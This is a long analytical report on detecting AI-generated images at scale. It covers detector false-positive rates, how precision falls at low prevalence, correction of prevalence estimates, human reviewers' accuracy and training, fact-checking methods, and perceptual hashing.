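B-Free wrongly flagged 3.1% of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench and 27.8% of those in CONVEX. The threshold doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used an equivalent one. Chrysidis and colleagues flagged images with a raw score above zero, which on B-Free's scale corresponds to the probability above 0.5 that Yu and colleagues used. Neither study explains the gap, so what follows is inference.

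Wrong labels probably account for some of these false positives. Chrysidis and colleagues checked 100 of the miscaptioned images by hand and agreed with 92 of the labels. If 8% of all the miscaptioned images were really AI-generated and B-Free flagged every one of them, its false-positive rate on the real photographs would still be about 22%. Because the sample was small, the share of wrong labels could plausibly be as high as 15%, but even then B-Free would be wrongly flagging about 15% of the real photographs.

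The kind of photograph probably matters more. Five news sites supplied 565 of the 638 photographs in WildAIGC-Bench, mostly in galleries with credited photographers. These files have been resaved only a few times. A miscaptioned photograph on X is often an old picture that people have saved, cropped and posted many times. It may also be a screenshot, a collage or a picture with text across it. Chrysidis and colleagues don't describe removing such images.

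B-Free's results on other test sets support this explanation. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it wrongly flagged 7.3% of the photographs in SynthWildX, which come from X, and 9.4% of those in ITW-SM, which come from verified social media accounts. ITW-SM excludes memes, screenshots and images with heavy text. Ordinary sharing on a platform therefore seems to raise B-Free's false-positive rate by several percentage points, and most of the gap is probably due to repeated sharing, screenshots and added text.

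The other systems also had high false-positive rates in CONVEX, from 15% to 31%, while the general models in WildAIGC-Bench averaged 5.6%. The two studies used different general models, but the pattern suggests that the cause lies more in the images or their labels than in B-Free. B-Free produced about 3,000 false alarms in CONVEX, and checking a few hundred by hand would show which explanation accounts for more of them. Until then, the 3.1% is best read as a rate for clean news photographs, and the higher figure as a rough guide to the rate for recirculated pictures.

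### Thresholds, prior exposure and uncaught fakes

Both studies ran the visual detectors at fixed thresholds, which can make a detector look worse than it is. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) found that detectors tend to score images from unfamiliar generators too low, so that many fall just under the threshold. They corrected this by shifting every raw score by the same constant, chosen with about 100 images from the new source. This raised RINE's accuracy on GenImage from 81.8% to 97.9%. A version that needs no labels did almost as well. It works by finding a balance point between two clusters of scores, one for photographs and one for AI images, so it may not work where AI images are too rare to form a cluster.

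A better threshold would recover less on WildAIGC-Bench. PE-518's AUC fell from an average of 0.99 on the older benchmarks to 0.57 there, and B-Free's from 0.92 to 0.75, so a new threshold still has some room to improve B-Free's accuracy. Chrysidis and colleagues do not report AUC, so it is unclear how much of the decline in CONVEX a new threshold could reverse.

The main doubt about the general models is whether their training data included the images, a possibility both studies acknowledge. This could partly explain Gemma's higher recall on images from early 2023. A cleaner test would use only images that first appeared after a model's training ended.

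Both collections also consist of images that somebody had already identified as manipulated or AI-generated. WildAIGC-Bench required a source that documented the manipulation, and 131 of its 600 AI images came from Lead Stories. CONVEX required a Community Notes contributor to notice the post. In about 9% of the notes on AI-generated images, the contributor named an AI model, most often Grok, and sometimes linked to a chatbot's verdict as evidence. Some labels may therefore depend on the kind of system that the study later tested.

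This selection could bias the results in either direction. Fact-checkers often identify a fake by its visible glitches or a SynthID watermark, and fakes without either are probably harder for detectors too, so real recall may be lower than both studies found. But fact-checkers also concentrate on convincing images that have spread widely, and crude fakes that nobody debunked would be easier to detect.

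## What do error rates mean across millions of images?

Nearly half the images in WildAIGC-Bench are AI-generated or AI-edited, and about 92% of B-Free's flags there were correct. If B-Free made errors at the same rates in a collection where only 1% of the images were AI-generated or AI-edited, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

### Precision and prevalence

Call the prevalence p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. In a collection of N images, p × N are manipulated, and the detector flags r × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N are genuine, and it wrongly flags f × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

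precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, but call the result the positive predictive value.

Yu and colleagues measured a recall of 36.33% and a false-positive rate of 3.13% for B-Free on WildAIGC-Bench. At those rates, if 10,000 of a million images were manipulated, the detector would correctly flag 3,633 of them and wrongly flag 30,987 of the 990,000 unmanipulated photographs. Only 3,633 of its 34,620 flags would be correct, a precision of 10.5%.

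| Prevalence | Manipulated images per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 363 | 31,269 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3,633 | 30,987 | 10.5% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 36,330 | 28,170 | 56.3% |

Most of the images are genuine in every row, so the number of false flags hardly changes, while the number of correct flags rises in proportion to the prevalence. Half of B-Free's flags would be correct at a prevalence of about 8%.

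At 1% prevalence, even a detector that caught every manipulated image would have a precision of only 24% if its false-positive rate stayed at 3.13%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate system in the same test, would have a precision of 28%. With its error rates on the CONVEX images from X, B-Free would have a precision below 2%, although wrong labels probably make that figure too low.

To reach 90% precision at 1% prevalence with its current recall, B-Free could raise only about 400 false flags per million images, a false-positive rate of 0.04%. Most test sets are too small to show whether a detector's false-positive rate is that low. The 3.13% rate comes from 20 false alarms on 638 photographs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0% to 4.8%, or from 20,000 to 47,000 false flags per million images.

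A detector that raises no false alarms in a test can still raise many across millions of images. When a test produces none, the upper 95% limit on the true false-alarm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of real photographs tested. A test of 1,000 photographs with no false alarms is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false flags per million real photographs. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), two detectors raised no false alarms on one part of the data, but one of the two raised a false alarm on the full dataset, even though it flagged very few images. The paper therefore warns against assuming that the other detector's rate is zero.

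### A detector for one kind of rare fake

Searching for a single kind of fake can give a very low false-positive rate. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* to count AI-generated profile pictures on Twitter. In March 2023 they followed a random 1% of public tweets and downloaded the profile pictures of the accounts that posted them, 14,989,385 in all. They looked only for faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, which shows a new face from the generator StyleGAN2 at every visit. Earlier investigations had suggested that most generated profile pictures came from that site.

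The first stage, a fast face detector, discarded any picture in which it found no face or only a small one, which removed 56.94% of the collection. In a test, it kept all 1,000 known fakes. This filter saved computation and removed logos and plain colours, which a classifier trained on faces might have flagged by mistake.

For the second stage, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier. They uploaded fakes from the website and ordinary photographs of faces to Twitter, downloaded them again, and trained on the results. They also added profile pictures from the accounts with the most followers as genuine examples, because the owners were unlikely to use a generated face. On test images that had been through Twitter, the classifier's AUC was 0.9998, compared with 0.64 to 0.92 for three existing detectors. A version trained on images that had not been through Twitter still reached 0.997.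 Ricker and colleagues point out that even this small difference can mean many more false positives in a collection of this size.

To choose a threshold, they took a random tenth of the collection and labelled by hand the 1,000 highest-scoring pictures that had passed the face filter. To help them decide, they used a program to check the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which StyleGAN2 puts in almost the same place in every face. If the face was aligned this way, they also used StyleGAN2 to try to recreate it, which works better for generated faces than for real ones. They labelled 725 pictures as fake, 185 as real and 90 as "unsure".

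They used half of the pictures labelled fake or real to pick the threshold with the best F1, a score that balances precision against recall. That threshold was 0.99, far above the usual 0.5. On the other half, the detector missed 3.03% of the fakes, and 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real. It also missed 2.75% of 1,420 fake profile pictures that other people had documented.

Across the full collection the detector flagged 7,723 accounts, or 0.052%. If 1.4% of these flags were wrong, there were about 108 false flags among some 14.98 million genuine pictures:

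108 ÷ 14,980,000 ≈ 0.0007%

That is about one genuine picture in 140,000. A detector with B-Free's false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 469,000 of the same pictures. The face filter accounts for part of the difference, since the rate was about one in 60,000 among the pictures that reached the classifier.

A test on labelled photographs could not easily have established such a low rate, because it would have needed more than 400,000 photographs with no false alarms. Labelling a sample of high-scoring pictures took far less work. But the 1.4% corresponds to only about five wrong flags out of roughly 357, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.6% to 3.2%.

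The "unsure" pictures could matter more. If the flags were spread evenly, about 770 of them fell in the labelled tenth, but only about 710 flagged pictures were labelled fake or real. The other 60 or so were presumably labelled "unsure". If all of these were real faces, about 9% of the flags were wrong, though the false-positive rate would still be below 0.005%. They are unlikely to all be real, because most of the "unsure" pictures resembled the website's faces.

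Ricker and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed some fakes, because any with a very low score would have escaped both the detector and the hand-labelling. There were probably few of these, since only three of 1,000 known fakes scored below the lowest-scoring picture in the sample.

They compared their pipeline with a simpler method from another research team, which checks only whether the eyes are where StyleGAN2 puts them. Some real faces have the same alignment, and in that team's own evaluation about 86% of the flagged pictures were real. On the Twitter collection, the method would have produced about 73,000 candidates for somebody to check. It also missed several hundred likely fakes, many of them misaligned because somebody had zoomed in slightly.

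The detector achieved its very low false-positive rate by targeting a narrow class of images. It was not built to find faces from other generators or AI-edited photographs, so the 0.052% figure does not cover all manipulated profile pictures on Twitter. A platform that wants to find every kind of manipulated image cannot rely on a fixed face position or train on a single generator's output.

### Correcting the share of flagged images

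A researcher who wants to know only how common manipulated images are does not need every flag to be right. If the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. The share of images that a detector flags, q, is made up of correct and false flags:

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the prevalence gives

p = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct surveys for faulty tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails when r equals f, since a detector that flags genuine and manipulated images equally often provides no information. In the worked case, B-Free flagged 3.462% of the million images, and the formula recovers the true share of manipulated images: (3.462 − 3.13) ÷ (36.33 − 3.13) = 1%.

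The formula recovers the prevalence only because the example treats the error rates as exact. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that researchers estimate these rates from data, so the rates are never certain, and that the formula often gives a negative prevalence. Both problems arise with B-Free. If its true false-positive rate lies between 2.0% and 4.8%, the same share of flagged images implies a prevalence anywhere from −4% to +4%. B-Free could not tell a collection with 1% manipulated images from one with none. A bigger collection would not help, because the uncertainty comes from estimating the rate on 638 test photographs.

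### The 2025 Canadian election

The correction is more useful when a detector makes few false alarms and manipulated images are fairly common. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,778 posts with images, collected from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the last week of April 2025. Its detector, trained on more than five million real and generated images, flagged 5.9% of them.

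To measure its errors, they used 1,057 genuine and 163 fake images from the same social media data. People had checked the labels with reverse image search and metadata. The detector found 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the genuine images. The corrected prevalence is therefore

(0.059 − 0.008) ÷ (0.779 − 0.008) = 6.6%

Livernoche and colleagues did not make this correction, but they note that their figure is an underestimate because the detector misses some fakes. That is true overall, but where fakes are rare, false alarms can outnumber the missed fakes. With these error rates, the two are equal when about 3.5% of images are fake. Below that, the detector flags more images than there are fakes. The table applies the same error rates to each platform.

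| Platform | Posts | Share flagged | Corrected prevalence | False alarms as a share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 121,168 | 7.9% | 9.1% | 9% |
| Reddit | 1,440 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 23% |
| Bluesky | 65,170 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 36% |

About a tenth of the flags on X are false alarms, compared with about a third on Bluesky. The detector flagged images 3.6 times as often on X as on Bluesky, but after correction, AI images were five times as common on X.

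The sampling error in the share of flagged posts is only about 0.1 percentage points, because there are so many posts. The validation set adds much more uncertainty because it has only 163 labelled fakes. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 71% to 84%, and across that range the corrected prevalence varies between 6.2% and 7.3%.

For Bluesky, the false alarms are the bigger problem. The 0.8% false-alarm rate comes from just eight wrongly flagged images, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.5%. At the lower rate, 2.4% of Bluesky's images would be fake and a sixth of the flags would be false alarms. At the higher rate, 0.9% would be fake and two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. Narrowing this range would take more labelled real photographs, preferably from Bluesky, while more labelled fakes would help little.

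The same problem affects a result about how often people saw the fakes. Flagged posts received only 0.5% of all views on X. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine posts regardless of popularity, false alarms alone should have received more views than that, and the formula gives a prevalence of −0.4%. These figures can still be consistent, because a small number of posts may attract most of the views and the detector may make fewer mistakes on popular posts. The 0.5% figure suggests that fakes received a small share of views, but it can't be used to estimate that share.

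An earlier project provides a rough check on the overall prevalence without using the detector. In that project, described in *OpenFake* (Livernoche, Arodi and colleagues, 2025), researchers examined more than 2,000 randomly sampled images from the three platforms by hand and identified the 163 fakes, about 8% of the sample at most. This is close to the corrected 6.6%, although the sample covered only 72 hours and its mix of platforms may have been different.

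People found the validation set's fakes by hand, so it probably lacks the ones that are hardest to recognise, and the detector's real recall may be below 77.9%. The set also contains only 1,220 of the more than 2,000 images examined. If the others were left out because nobody could verify them, both true error rates may be higher than the measured ones.

The result also depends on what counts as a fake. Livernoche and colleagues report that many of the flagged images with no political content were simple logo edits or overlays, which few readers would expect a count of deepfakes to include.

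### Validation on images from elsewhere

A study of the 2024 US election reported a higher figure with a much less suitable validation set. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, an early version of a paper published as *Synthetic Politics*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a one-word answer on whether each of 2,462,132 images from election-related posts was AI-generated. It gave a usable answer for about 90.5% of the images and flagged 12.33% of those as AI-generated.

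GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 on a test set of 2,400 images, but none of them came from the election posts. Half were AI images: 400 generated profile faces from Twitter, 400 DALL-E pictures from a Reddit forum for sharing them, and 400 pictures from Midjourney's own website. The other half came from LAION-400M, a general collection of web images.

But a single F1 score does not give the two error rates that the correction needs. When half the test images are AI-generated, F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f), where r is the share of AI-generated images the detector catches and f is the share of real images it wrongly flags. Several very different pairs of error rates give an F1 of 0.96.

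| Recall | False-positive rate | F1 on the test set | Corrected prevalence in the election images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.3% | 0% | 0.96 | 13.4% |
| 96% | 4% | 0.96 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 0.96 | 4.4% |

The same score is therefore consistent with about 4% to 13% of the election images being AI-generated. Even this range holds only if GPT-4o makes errors on election posts at the same rates as on the test images. That is doubtful because the posts presumably include many memes, screenshots and repeatedly shared pictures, and repeated sharing lowered GPT-4o's recall in the tests by Li and colleagues. The roughly 234,000 images without a usable answer may also differ from the rest, since GPT-4o often refused images because they were sensitive.

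The Canadian study's validation set was half the size but more informative, because it came from the posts the researchers wanted to measure and they reported the two error rates separately. Chen, Ye and colleagues could have obtained similar evidence by labelling a random sample of their own images. About 400 flagged images would be enough to estimate precision to within 5 percentage points if the labels were reliable, and a separate sample of unflagged images would show how many fakes the model missed. Without this evidence, the difference between 12.33% in one election and 5.9% in the other could reflect the detectors as much as the elections.

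The Canadian table applies one pair of error rates to every platform, a weakness that better models can reduce. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied text, but their method would also suit images. They ran one or two detectors on about 5.1 million web pages and let the error rates vary with features such as language, type of website and text length. One detector made fewer false alarms than the other on government and university websites but more on commercial ones, so a single rate for each detector would have distorted the comparison.

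To estimate false alarms, they used pages from before 2022, when AI-written text was still so rare that almost any flag had to be wrong. They estimated that 24% of pages contained AI text in August 2026, with an interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. Researchers could do something similar with photographs posted before image generators became popular. These old posts would help only with AI-generated images, because people were already editing photographs by other means. Platforms may also have compressed pictures differently then.

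### Computing cost and cheap first filters

Public figures for how many images platforms handle are rough. Chivaran and Ni cite an article whose title puts the number of images shared online at 3.2 billion a day. Red Hat Research's project page, *Disinformation Detection at Scale*, sets a design goal of algorithms that can process upwards of a billion images a day, or about 11,600 a second. If 1% of a billion daily images were manipulated, B-Free's error rates would produce about 31 million false flags a day, and the Twitter study's false-positive rate would produce about 7,000.

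Few detectors are cheap enough to run on every upload. Chen, Ye and colleagues sent their 2.5 million images to GPT-4o through OpenAI's batch service to save time and money, and a large platform might receive that many images within minutes or hours. The usual solution is to run a cheap filter on every image and an expensive model only on the images the filter passes on. Suppose the filter costs 1 unit per image and passes on 5% of images to a model that costs 100 units per image. The average cost is then 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per image instead of 100.

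The risk is that the filter discards a manipulated image before it reaches the better model. The face filter in the Twitter study worked well because every target was a large face, but no equally simple test exists for manipulated images in general. B-Free could serve as a first filter for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the worked case, it would pass on only 34,620 of the million images, but it would discard 64% of the manipulated ones. Lowering its threshold would keep more manipulated images but also pass on many more photographs.

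Requiring both models to flag an image would raise precision, but how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would flag 2,180 manipulated images and about 490 genuine photographs, for a precision of 82%. If B-Free also flagged every photograph that Gemini wrongly flags, there would be about 15,500 false flags, and precision would be 12% with the same number of correct flags. To find out which case is closer to the truth, an operator would have to run both models on a large set of genuine photographs.

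Meta instead filters posts by audience size. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that the company runs on posts with more than 500 views, which still amounts to millions of posts a day. The detector combines an image encoder with a small language model of 3 billion parameters, and crops images to 448×448 pixels to save computation. The system runs on four server nodes with Nvidia H100 processors. If these handle, say, 4 million posts a day at full capacity, a billion images a day would need about 1,000 nodes. The audience filter makes sense because an image that almost nobody sees can mislead few people. However, an image that spreads quickly will already have been viewed hundreds of times before the detector examines it.

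On test posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, the detector had a precision of 88.6% and a recall of 85.3%. Its precision would be lower on a stream with fewer AI images. Yang, Yan and colleagues do not state what share of the test posts were AI-generated, but it was 15% in the training data that they collected in the same way. If the test set had the same share, the false-positive rate was about 1.9%, and precision would fall to about 31% on a stream where 1% of images were AI-generated. The labels came partly from simple rules, such as whether the post or its comments mentioned AI, so the test may have counted unlabelled AI images as genuine.

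Meta added up the detector's results for each account instead of acting on single flags. It picked out accounts that posted too much AI content, exempted those with high engagement, and showed posts from the remaining accounts less often to new and occasional users. An occasional false alarm does little harm here, since one wrong flag among many posts will not make an account stand out. But false alarms are not always random. If a photographer's usual editing style or camera settings trigger the detector, it will flag that person's pictures repeatedly, and adding up the flags will make the mistake look more certain.

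## Can people review the images without help?

A platform could have people check images before it acts on them, but people judging recent AI images by eye do little better than guessing. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. Random guessing would identify 50%.

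### Accuracy by eye

An online game called "Real or Not Quiz" collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people around the world. They were right 62% of the time, and did better on portraits than on landscapes, according to Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*

In a study by Li and colleagues, people who judged everyday scenes recognised 80% of the photographs and 58% of the AI images. A second group, who judged what the researchers call special scenarios, recognised 79% of the photographs but only 40% of the AI images. Both groups therefore mistook about 20% of the photographs for AI images. B-Free made the same mistake with 3.1% of the photographs in WildAIGC-Bench, but those were different photographs, so the comparison is rough.

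A platform cannot pick good reviewers by asking people how sure they are. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which some ordinary participants did better than some super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants were generally confident regardless of how well they did. ANU Reporter's account of the same study attributes much of this confidence to experience with older AI images, which often had distorted teeth or glasses that merged into the face. Such errors are now far less common.

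More time may help a little. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes an experiment with older generators in which people did better the longer they looked. But looking longer doesn't help if the image has no visible flaw.

### Conventional edits

People also do poorly on photographs edited with ordinary software. In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) showed 268 people 16 unaltered photographs and 16 edited ones. The images came from a Reddit forum where users compete to alter pictures. Participants who received no help averaged 18.02 correct answers out of 32 (56%), compared with the 16 expected from guessing.

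The edits were copy-moves, splices, touch-ups and erasures, in which the editor removes something and fills the gap. Erasures were the hardest to spot, which makes sense because the viewer has to notice that something is missing. This is worrying for work on misinformation, since none of the 24 systems tested in WildAIGC-Bench detected that someone had removed two parked vehicles from outside a shop.

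Hoq and colleagues asked whether each image was real or altered, but not where the edit was, so a correct answer doesn't show that the person had found the edit. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Earlier experiments suggest that few people look for edits systematically. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) cites a study in which only 2% of participants zoomed in or used another careful strategy without being told to, although doing so helped. It also cites work in which people often missed shadows that the light source could not have cast. The geometric checks that still work on a compressed picture are therefore of little use to viewers who don't think to apply them.

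In the same Reddit-image experiment, Hoq and colleagues told a second group when their answers were wrong, and gave a third group the same feedback plus a short lesson on the type of edit. These groups averaged 22.09 and 22.25 correct answers (69% and 70%), so the lesson added almost nothing to the feedback. Half the images were genuine, so participants couldn't have gained four points just by calling more images altered.

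But the feedback continued throughout the test. Hoq and colleagues did not measure how well people did after it stopped, and moderators rarely learn whether their verdicts were right. They also found that slower answers were less often correct, the opposite of the Kellogg result. The most likely reason is that people spend longer on difficult images.

### Training people to spot AI images

The largest recent gain comes from *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), which trained 45 people to use general impressions instead of looking for glitches. The training was based on the observation that AI faces tend to be unusually average. They are more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than human faces, but less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Untrained people notice these qualities but often misinterpret them and suspect the odd-looking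 face, which is more likely to be human.

Participants rated about 100 faces on the six qualities. The researchers told them which faces were AI-generated but left them to work out how the qualities differed. In a test with new faces, participants had to pick the one AI face out of three. The researchers' own article, *People can learn to spot AI faces* by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Everyone improved. Results from a separate group who took the test twice without training showed that practice did not explain the gain. A Canadian laboratory got equally strong results.

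The three-face test is easier than a moderator's job in one respect. Participants knew that exactly one face was AI-generated, so they only had to choose the most suspicious. Moderators looking at a single profile picture have no such guarantee, so they must decide how suspicious it has to look before they treat it as fake.

The gains are smaller for more varied scenes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk on the typical flaws of AI images. Each analyst judged about 40 images before the talk and 40 after. Half saw image set A first and then set B, and the other half saw them in the opposite order.

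The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 points from a baseline of 72%, and by 14 points on real photographs. These figures appear to be wrong because they come from a regression term that measures how much more one group's scores changed than the other's. Both groups were trained, so the effect of training cancels out, and the remaining difference mostly reflects set A being easier than set B. The effect of training is the change in scores on the same set, which the paper's published coefficients also give.

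| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs recognised, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Photographs recognised, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI images recognised, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI images recognised, set B | 77% | 84% |

On these figures, training raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points overall, which is less than the paper reports. The gain was about 3 points on photographs and 8 on AI images. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages over both groups, is consistent with these gains. It found that the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart (p = 0.003). They also became slightly more inclined to call an image AI-generated, though that change could be due to chance.

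### Distrust of real photographs

Some training makes people better at spotting AI images but worse at recognising real ones. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier study in which accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on AI faces and fell by 5 on real ones. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or none. The trained group scored 2.79 points higher overall, but the training seemed to make them worse at recognising real faces.

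Gaining 20 percentage points of accuracy on fakes and losing 5 on real photographs is worthwhile in an experiment with equal numbers of each. But in a collection of a million images where 1% are manipulated, it would mean finding 2,000 more fakes and wrongly flagging another 49,500 real photographs.

Other training has avoided this problem. Geissler and colleagues tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, tips with example images, and a game in which players clicked on the flaw. The lessons improved recognition of AI images by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, seeing a few examples raised accuracy from 42% to 56% on AI images and from 78% to 82% on photographs. The choice of examples probably matters. Kamali and colleagues included photographs with compression marks and poor focus in their talk to teach analysts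 that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated.

There is less evidence on whether gains from training last. Hoq and colleagues, Kamali and colleagues, and Dawel and colleagues all tested people during training or soon after it. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites one face-training method whose effect lasted at least 20 days. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news worked at first in the United States, but the effect faded.

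It is even less certain that training carries over to new generators. The written tips in Geissler and colleagues' study are to look for extra fingers, glossy skin and unreadable text, which newer models produce less often. Kamali and colleagues used images from 2024 systems. Dawel and colleagues hope that general impressions will remain useful after specific glitches disappear, but they trained and tested people only on faces from StyleGAN3, and say they have no evidence yet for other models. When a new generator appears, a trainer can replace the examples, just as a developer can retrain a detector, but every reviewer would then need another session.

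### The hours needed

The analysts in the Kamali study took 27 seconds per image on average. At 30 seconds each, a million images would take 8,333 hours to review, or about four years of full-time work. Reviewing a billion images a day would take more than a million people working eight-hour shifts without breaks, every day of the week.

Reviewing only the images that a detector flags would save time. In the worked case in which 1% of a million images are manipulated, B-Free flags 34,620 images, which would take one person about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, to review. But reviewers would never see the 6,367 manipulated images that B-Free missed. These make up about one in every 152 of the 965,380 unflagged images, so even a reviewer who recognised every fake on sight would need about 76 minutes to find each one. A random sample of the unflagged images can help estimate how many fakes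 the detector misses, but it will contain very few of them.

### What fact-checkers do differently

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at judging images by eye. Before their training, the intelligence analysts were about as accurate as members of the public, who had judged the larger collection from which the analysts' images were drawn. Skilled reviewers instead have a habit of looking for evidence outside the image.

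One way to check an image is to find the original, often with a reverse image search. Lead Stories did this with the fake Pentagon picture. Comparing an image with its original shows whether it was edited, however good the edit is, and exactly what changed.

Reviewers can also check the claimed place and time. Street signs, buildings, weather and the direction of shadows may contradict the caption, and an earlier copy online shows that the picture is not new. Unlike a detector, these checks also work on genuine photographs with false captions.

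A wholly generated image has no original to find, so the reviewer has to compare it with other views of the event. Many people usually photograph a large protest or a collapsed building in a city from different positions, so a dramatic scene that appears in only one picture is suspicious. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI image showing serious damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services, according to Kamali and colleagues. A current photograph from a trusted person nearby might have shown sooner whether the bridge was damaged, although a railway has good reason to inspect a bridge anyway.

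These methods need skill as well as time. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. The methods can also fail for experts when an event is too recent or too obscure for other pictures of it to exist. Some pictures also leave little to check. Researchers who labelled 1,000 high-scoring Twitter profile pictures with the help of software could not decide on 90 of them.

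Investigating an image also takes much longer than glancing at it. If each investigation took 15 minutes, checking the 34,620 images B-Free flags would take 8,655 hours, more than looking at all one million images for 30 seconds each. Investigating only the images that both B-Free and Gemini 3.8 Flash flag would take between about 670 and 4,400 hours, depending on how often the two models wrongly flag the same photographs. Platforms therefore have to choose which images to investigate, and popular posts are a sensible place to start. But volunteers who write Community Notes on X typically take 8 to 12 hours to produce a first note on a misleading image, and by then a popular image has already spread.

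### People working with a detector

People and detectors may do better together if they make different mistakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where users judge suspicious media together, cites a 2022 experiment by Groh and colleagues that supports this. People and a detector made different errors, and crowds told the detector's prediction could do better. The experiment used videos, so it is only indirect evidence about still images.

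The table shows what reviewers might add in the worked case if they look at each image for 30 seconds, are as accurate as Li and colleagues' participants were on everyday scenes, and make mistakes unrelated to B-Free's.

| Method | Review time | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free alone | None | 3,633 | 30,987 | 10.5% |
| People look at every image | 8,333 hours | 5,829 | 197,505 | 2.9% |
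| People look at B-Free's flags | 290 hours | 2,118 | 6,182 | 25.5% |

People who looked at every image would find more fakes than B-Free, but only about one in 35 of their flags would be right. If they checked only B-Free's flags instead, they would remove four-fifths of the false alarms, but they would also mistake 1,515 of the fakes B-Free had caught for photographs and discard them. About three-quarters of the remaining flags would still be wrong, which is too many for labelling people's posts automatically. The check would still help in choosing which images to investigate properly, since it would cut the list from 34,620 to 8,300.

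Even this benefit depends on reviewers judging the images for themselves. If they accept whatever the detector flags, the results in the last row become the same as those in the first, despite 290 hours of work. How often reviewers of still images do this is an open question, but some people, including some Community Notes contributors, do treat an AI verdict as evidence.

Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake. If they find that nine out of ten flags are false, they may start to dismiss them all, including the correct ones. Most experiments can't show how likely this is because at least half of their images are fakes. Rehman and colleagues suggest testing people with different proportions of fakes. A platform could reduce both problems by asking for the reviewer's own verdict before showing the detector's score. It could also add images it already knows are real or fake to the review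 queue, and count how often reviewers accept a false flag or dismiss a correct one.

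## How does matching against known images help?

A matching system checks whether an image, or another version of it, is already in a database, whereas a detector estimates whether the image is manipulated. If someone has already investigated the image, the platform can reuse the verdict. Guillaro and colleagues found 9,646 copies of 162 viral images. At 15 minutes per investigation, checking every copy separately would take about 2,400 hours, compared with about 40 hours to check each image once.

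Matching also helps catch miscaptioned photographs, which a pixel-based detector cannot do. If a photograph captioned as today's protest matches one posted ten years ago, the caption is wrong.

### Perceptual hashing

An exact comparison of files would miss most copies, because recompression changes the file even when the picture looks the same. A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses an image. PDQ, a hash from Meta, works like this:

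1. Shrink the image to 64×64 pixels and keep only the brightness.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform that JPEG uses, but to the whole small picture instead of to 8×8 blocks. Keep 256 coefficients for broad patterns.
3. Write 1 for each coefficient above the median and 0 for the rest, which gives a code of 256 bits.
4. To compare two images, count the positions where their bits differ. This count is the Hamming distance, and the images match if it is no higher than a chosen threshold.

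The table shows steps 3 and 4 with only eight coefficients and invented values.

| Image | Coefficients | Median | Hash | Bits different from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52, −18, 7, 31, −4, −26, 12, −9 | 1.5 | 10110010 | – |
| Recompressed copy | 50, −17, 1, 30, 3, −25, 11, −10 | 2 | 10011010 | 2 |
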